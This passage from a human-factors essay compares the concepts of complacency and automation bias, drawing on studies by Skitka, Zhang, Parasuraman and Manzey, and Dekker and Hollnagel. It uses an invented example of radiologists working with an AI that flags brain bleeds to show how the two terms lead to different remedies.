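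Attention and weighing can also combine. If other work reduced what an operator takes in from a clear gauge until that gauge was no more useful than the jittery one, the operator would follow 54% of the wrong advice instead of 7%, without giving the aid any more weight for a given reading. This may have happened in the 1993 experiment. The routine's silence could have influenced people in both conditions, but done little harm when they saw the gauges well and a lot when they were busy.

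### When people know how reliable each source is

The scenario studies by Skitka and her colleagues removed checking from the task. In the first, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying an aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story.

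The versions covered every combination of three reliability levels for the computer, three for the gauges, and a near or far airport. The levels were 50%, 80%, and a top level that Skitka's report gives as 99% in some places and 90% in others. A choice that followed the computer scored +1 and one that followed the gauges scored −1, so an average of 0 meant no overall preference.

The average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The average was −0.01 in a second study, in which 69 students dealt with a possible engine fault in a car, and 0.04 in a third, in which 61 students dealt with a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

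Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, rather than because they notice a contradiction and discount it. The studies support that, since students who were shown both sets of information had no general preference for the computer.

They don't rule out discounting, though, because stating the reliabilities makes the weighing much easier. A student only had to compare two percentages on a page, whereas a pilot has to judge how far to trust a gauge that has behaved oddly before. People who can use a stated reliability correctly may still misjudge one they have to estimate themselves.

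People also differed in ways the average doesn't show. In the aircraft study, the most common individual scores were −0.33 and +0.33, so one group leaned towards the gauges and another towards the computer. Students who leaned towards the computer tended to score higher on closed-mindedness, but the correlation was only 0.26, and the other two studies each found a link with a different trait. The studies tested so many traits that these links could be due to chance.

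People in the car and reactor studies also preferred acting to doing nothing. For half of the students in the reactor study, the computer recommended a shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and for the other half it was the reverse. The average scores imply that students chose the shutdown in 68% of cases when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges indicated a fault. The preference was stronger when ignoring a real fault could have released radiation. In the car study, it appeared when stopping was safe but disappeared when the driver had to pull over in a dangerous neighbourhood.

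This matters for the earlier simulator experiments because the aid's wrong instructions were to act, while the gauges generally implied that students should do nothing or do something else. Some of the commission errors may have come from a readiness to press a button when in doubt, rather than from inattention or special deference to computers.

An inclination to act can't fully explain automation bias. In the prescribing experiment, following a wrong alert meant leaving out a drug, and students did so in 64% of the cases with wrong alerts. However, they had an incentive to accept the alert, since overriding it required giving a reason.

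### How long the decision takes

Response times offer another way to separate the effects of attention from those of weighing evidence. Evidence-accumulation models treat a decision as a race between the possible answers. Evidence for each answer accumulates, and the person chooses the first answer to reach a threshold. The models also include random variation, so the same display sometimes leads to different answers.

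Suppose a gauge contradicts the aid. Every second, the gauge adds 10 points to the right answer and, because it is a little ambiguous, 4 points to the aid's answer. The aid's advice adds another 5 points a second to that answer. The first answer to reach 100 points wins.

| | Right answer reaches 100 | Aid's answer reaches 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention to the gauge | 10.0 s | 11.1 s | Right answer |
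| Half as much taken in from the gauge | 20.0 s | 14.3 s | Aid's answer |
| Full attention, but the aid adds 8 points | 10.0 s | 8.3 s | Aid's answer |

Reduced attention and giving the aid too much weight both produce commission errors. Reduced attention makes people respond more slowly because they take in less information, whereas overweighting the aid makes them respond faster.

The difference disappears if someone who looks less also needs less evidence to decide. With a threshold of 50 points, the inattentive person chooses the aid's answer after about 7 seconds. Average response times are therefore not enough to settle the question, and researchers also need to estimate the threshold by comparing how long people take over right and wrong answers, with and without the aid.

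Zhang and colleagues measured response times in a task with no competing task and the evidence always in view. Thirty-six students had two seconds to decide whether a small shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In some sessions, an avatar above the shape suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82% of the time and another 50%, the same as guessing. Each student did 1,200 trials and learned after each one whether they had been right.

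To measure whether the suggestions made decisions more efficient, the researchers compared response times with and without them:

C(t) = ln F<sub>unaided</sub>(t) / ln F<sub>aided</sub>(t)

F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t. If they have made 50% of their responses by 600 milliseconds without the aid and 60% with it, C is −0.69 / −0.51, or about 1.36. A value above 1 means the aid made decisions more efficient, and a value below 1 means it made them less efficient.

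In the first experiment, C was generally about 1 when the suggestions were right. This doesn't fit the simplified race well, in which right advice adds points to the right answer and should make people faster. But reading the suggestion takes time, which could have cancelled out the gain. The students did benefit from the suggestions when the shapes were hard to classify. Both accounts predict this, because a person who finds a shape hard may give the advice more weight or stop studying the shape.

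The students also responded more slowly when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Someone who copied the aid without taking in the shape would be equally fast in both cases, so many of the students must have taken in both and noticed the conflict. They were also slower with the useless avatar than with none, so its suggestions seem to have taken up some of their attention.

In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. The aid's reliability then mattered less, and whether each suggestion was right mattered more. Weighing advice by its source requires keeping track of the source, which is harder when the source keeps changing.

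Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students from the first experiment's analysis. These students got fewer than half of the hard shapes right when the more reliable avatar was wrong, and the researchers took this as a sign that they had not engaged with the task. But these students had also followed wrong advice most often, so the exclusion removed the strongest cases of automation bias. They may have copied the avatar without studying the shapes, or studied the shapes and trusted the avatar more. Their response times could help show which, since only students who weighed the shape against the suggestion should have slowed down when the two conflicted.

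## Are there good reasons to keep the two concepts apart?

Complacency and automation bias are worth keeping apart for practical reasons, even if withdrawn attention causes most of the errors under either name. Overlooking a problem that the automation missed can need a different remedy from accepting its wrong advice, and a single term makes it easy to choose the wrong remedy. However, the two existing terms do not separate these errors cleanly.

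### Four positions

Parasuraman and Manzey come closest to treating complacency and automation bias as one phenomenon, seen in monitoring and in decisions respectively, but they make an exception for discounting.

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey treated complacency as one cause of automation bias. On this view, complacent people are more likely to follow wrong advice, but people who aren't complacent can follow it too.

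Wickens, Clegg and colleagues described two failures, complacency when an aid gave no advice and automation bias when its advice was wrong.

The last position rejects the terms of the debate. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea about the mind that passes for a scientific explanation. Complacency was their main example, but much of their objection would also apply to some uses of "automation bias", which likewise explain errors by a state of mind that nobody has measured.

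### Arguments for separate terms

Researchers can measure complacency before anything goes wrong by comparing how often people check the system to how often they should. They usually measure automation bias by counting errors after the automation has failed. An operator who ignores the gauges all night while the plant runs perfectly has monitored badly but has made no wrong decision. The general practitioners who gave up correct prescriptions after receiving wrong advice made wrong decisions without having monitored badly.

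A merged term can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose a hospital uses AI to flag bleeding on brain scans, and 100 of 1,000 scans show bleeding. The AI misses 10 of these and wrongly flags 45 healthy scans. Radiologists overlook 4 of the 10 bleeds the AI missed and confirm 9 of the 45 false flags, so the hospital records 13 cases of "overreliance".

The hospital then asks radiologists to write down the evidence for every flag they confirm. This takes time away from searching the unflagged scans.

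| Error | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a bleed that the AI missed | 4 | 6 |
| Confirmed a false flag | 9 | 3 |
| Total "overreliance" | 13 | 9 |

These figures are invented, but the trade-off is plausible, because the Swedish air traffic controllers may have faced a similar one. Overreliance appears to have fallen by almost a third, but radiologists now overlook 50% more bleeds, and an overlooked bleed is probably much more dangerous than a false alarm that a second doctor can correct.

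This example gives a strong reason to separate omission errors from commission errors, but a weaker reason to separate complacency from automation bias, because both concepts include omission errors.

### Arguments for merging them

The overlap is easiest to see in two flight-simulator experiments, one by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) and the other by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Both groups counted the events that people missed when the automation did not report them, but the first experiment became a standard demonstration of complacency and the second of automation bias.

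Merritt and colleagues point out that researchers have often measured complacency by whether people detected a failure, or how long they took. That makes complacency hard to tell from an omission error, even though defining it by monitoring should have prevented this confusion.

Separate literatures can also lead researchers to study the same problems without connecting their work. Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019) reviews research on complacency without mentioning automation bias. Her newest reference dates from 2001, which explains why the 2010 review is missing, but Skitka and Mosier had already published on automation bias by 2001.

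Gawron's review describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could let automation decide whether a character was a letter or a number while they kept a marker on target by hand. The automation was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Students used it no less after it failed, and in a follow-up a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the period when it was failing. Gawron calls this over-reliance and treats it as an issue related to complacency, but the pilots' decision to let failing automation answer for them also looks much like automation bias.

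Merging the terms would bring such findings together but discard the distinction the hospital needed. A better division would classify each error by what the automation did and how far the person got in examining the raw data.

| What the person did | The automation missed a problem | The automation gave wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Did not check the raw data | Complacency or automation bias | Automation bias, with complacency as a cause |
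| Looked without taking it in | Complacency or automation bias | Automation bias |
| Noticed the evidence and discounted it | Automation bias | Automation bias |

The entries show which terms researchers could reasonably use for each error, although researchers do not all agree. "Automation bias" applies to every error listed, so it does little to identify what went wrong. "Complacency" is more specific, but it is unclear whether it applies when someone looks without taking anything in, because most standards for checking count only whether a person looked.

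### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Dekker and Hollnagel made three charges against folk models. The first is that they replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things that researchers can measure. The definition that Gawron quotes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US programme that collects incident reports from pilots and others, has this weakness. It describes complacency as "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance", but self-satisfaction is no easier to identify from a flight recorder than complacency is.

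The second charge is that nothing can prove a folk model wrong. Suppose an investigator infers from a missed fault that a ship's officers were complacent, then explains that they missed the fault because they were complacent. No evidence could count against this explanation, because the error is the only evidence for it.

The third charge is that people apply folk models to situations those models were never meant to describe. "Complacency" may fairly describe students who stop watching a simulated gauge, but that doesn't mean it explains a shipwreck or a missed cancer. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that human factors researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

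Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physical responses and people's own reports, with help from computer models. They also argued that each concept is distinct from performance, which matters because a concept that only means "performed badly" can't explain bad performance. Parasuraman and Manzey later treated the reply as a defence of complacency too.

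The reply works well for trust. A researcher can ask people how much they trust an aid and use their answers to predict how much they will check it, and that prediction can be wrong. This happened in the AutoCAMS experiment in which students kept checking thoroughly after their trust had recovered.

It works less well for complacency as Parasuraman and Manzey define it, because their third criterion is that performance must suffer. Merritt and colleagues criticize the similar view that researchers can infer complacency only after an error. They call it somewhat circular to define a concept partly by its assumed outcome, but they list performance failures in their own definition.

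Dropping that criterion would solve much of the problem. An operator would then be complacent if they checked less often than a stated standard required, whether or not anything went wrong. Researchers could find complacent operators who catch every failure and careful operators who miss one, so the claim that complacency causes missed failures could prove false. This definition is also close to what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted, since it describes what people do rather than how they feel.

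Their criticism is stronger against complacency potential, the supposed tendency behind the behaviour. Gawron describes a 2001 study by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students with high scores on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring, as expected, but also at tracking. If complacent people simply moved their attention from the automation to their manual tasks, they should have tracked at least as well as the others.

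Scores on the complacency questionnaire also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday mental lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The two sets of scores therefore share about half of their variation, and the complacency questionnaire may partly measure general absent-mindedness. That would explain the poor tracking without reference to automation.

The questionnaire has other problems. Its designers sorted its items into four groups after a study of 139 people, but later researchers often added all the items into one score. Merritt and colleagues note that researchers often group items wrongly when they have about that many people per item. Their own study used only 12 of the original items because they could not obtain the rest.

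A similar dispute arose over situation awareness. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, keeps the concept but argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On the Royal Majesty, this would mean asking why correct information from the Loran-C receiver and the lookouts never changed the ship's course, and not only what was wrong with the officers' attention. Complacency is harder to apply to a whole system, because it implies neglecting a duty to check, which a GPS receiver can't do.

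### What later work means by the terms

Merritt and colleagues take their three-part definition of complacency from the 2010 review. They say the resulting failures may include errors of commission, which they describe as "overreliance on flawed systems or failure to detect a misleading signal". Most automation bias researchers would count both as part of their subject.

They describe an omission error as a "failure to act on an accurate signal". If the signal is a correct gauge reading, the description fits the usual meaning. If the signal is a correct alarm, the description covers a person who ignores good automation, which is almost the opposite of relying on automation too much. A study that counted ignored alarms as omission errors could not be compared with Skitka's.

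Merritt and colleagues treat withdrawn attention as central to complacency and cite eye-tracking studies as evidence. These studies support their account of missed failures, but they do not show that the same lapse in attention causes people to accept wrong advice, even though the definition includes commission errors.

Medicine has its own versions. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, write that clinicians show automation bias when they accept a system's guidance and "cease searching for confirmatory evidence". They call complacency a related concept and describe when it occurs: people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. (Tiredness may not always have this effect, as the AutoCAMS experiment on sleep loss suggests.)

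A summary table in the same paper defines complacency differently, as giving a system's predictions "more weight than they deserve". This nearly swaps the two concepts. Stopping the search appears under automation bias, though Parasuraman and Manzey would call it an attentional failure, and overweighting appears under complacency, though they would call it a decision bias. To prevent complacency, a hospital that followed the text might reduce doctors' workload, while one that followed the table might teach them how often the AI is wrong.

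The newer work described earlier does not settle the question. The 2026 paper on advice from large language models relies on the 2010 review, so its case for a shared mechanism comes from older experiments on other kinds of automation. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not imply a shared attentional mechanism. Challen and colleagues assume that the concepts are related but do not argue that they have the same cause.

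### Designing one diagnostic aid

The hospital with the brain scans would get different advice from each position.

| Position | What the hospital would do first | How it would judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| One phenomenon | Cut interruptions and show the AI's result only after the radiologist has viewed the scan | How much of each scan radiologists view, flagged or not |
| Complacency as one cause of automation bias | Do the same, then ask radiologists to record what they saw at a flagged spot before confirming it | How many wrong confirmations follow incomplete viewing, and how many follow a correct record |
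| Two failures | Have a second radiologist reread some unflagged scans, and show how reliable each flag is | Overlooked bleeds and confirmed false flags, counted separately |
| Neither term | Watch radiologists at work and ask what gets in their way | Which steps they skip, and under what conditions |

These recommendations follow from the positions, but their proponents did not write them for this case. The approach that rejects both terms draws on more recent work by the same two critics. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating variation in how people work as a fault to remove, though they do not discuss complacency. They distinguish how designers and managers think people do a job (work-as-imagined) from how people actually do it (work-as-done). They suggest asking workers questions such as "What are the obstacles we're putting in your way to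 getting things done?"

Their example is a 1996 study of anaesthetists who had to use a new patient monitor during heart surgery. Before each operation, the team went through an elaborate set-up so that one window would show rapid changes in blood pressure. The team came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to recreate it every time. Counting how often anaesthetists looked at the monitor would not have revealed this.

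Asking the same questions at the hospital might show that the AI's result covers only part of the scan, or that radiologists can confirm a flag with one click but must fill in a form to reject it. The form would give radiologists an incentive to accept flags, similar to the medical students' incentive to accept alerts in the prescribing experiment. Telling radiologists to be less complacent would not remove that incentive.

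But interviews can't reveal lapses that people didn't notice, as with the warning codes on the Royal Majesty. Radiologists who glance at a flagged spot without taking it in may sincerely say they check every one, so the hospital would also need to compare their answers with records of what they viewed and what they could describe.

Hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has viewed the scan is consistent with most of the positions, and their supporters would disagree mainly about what to do if it failed. If radiologists still confirmed false flags after viewing every image, someone who believed in a single attentional cause would try to get them to read more carefully. Someone who accepted discounting as a separate cause would first check what the radiologists had written before they saw the flag. A radiologist who wrote "no bleeding" and then confirmed the flag already had the evidence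 and needs a better idea of how often the AI's flags are wrong.
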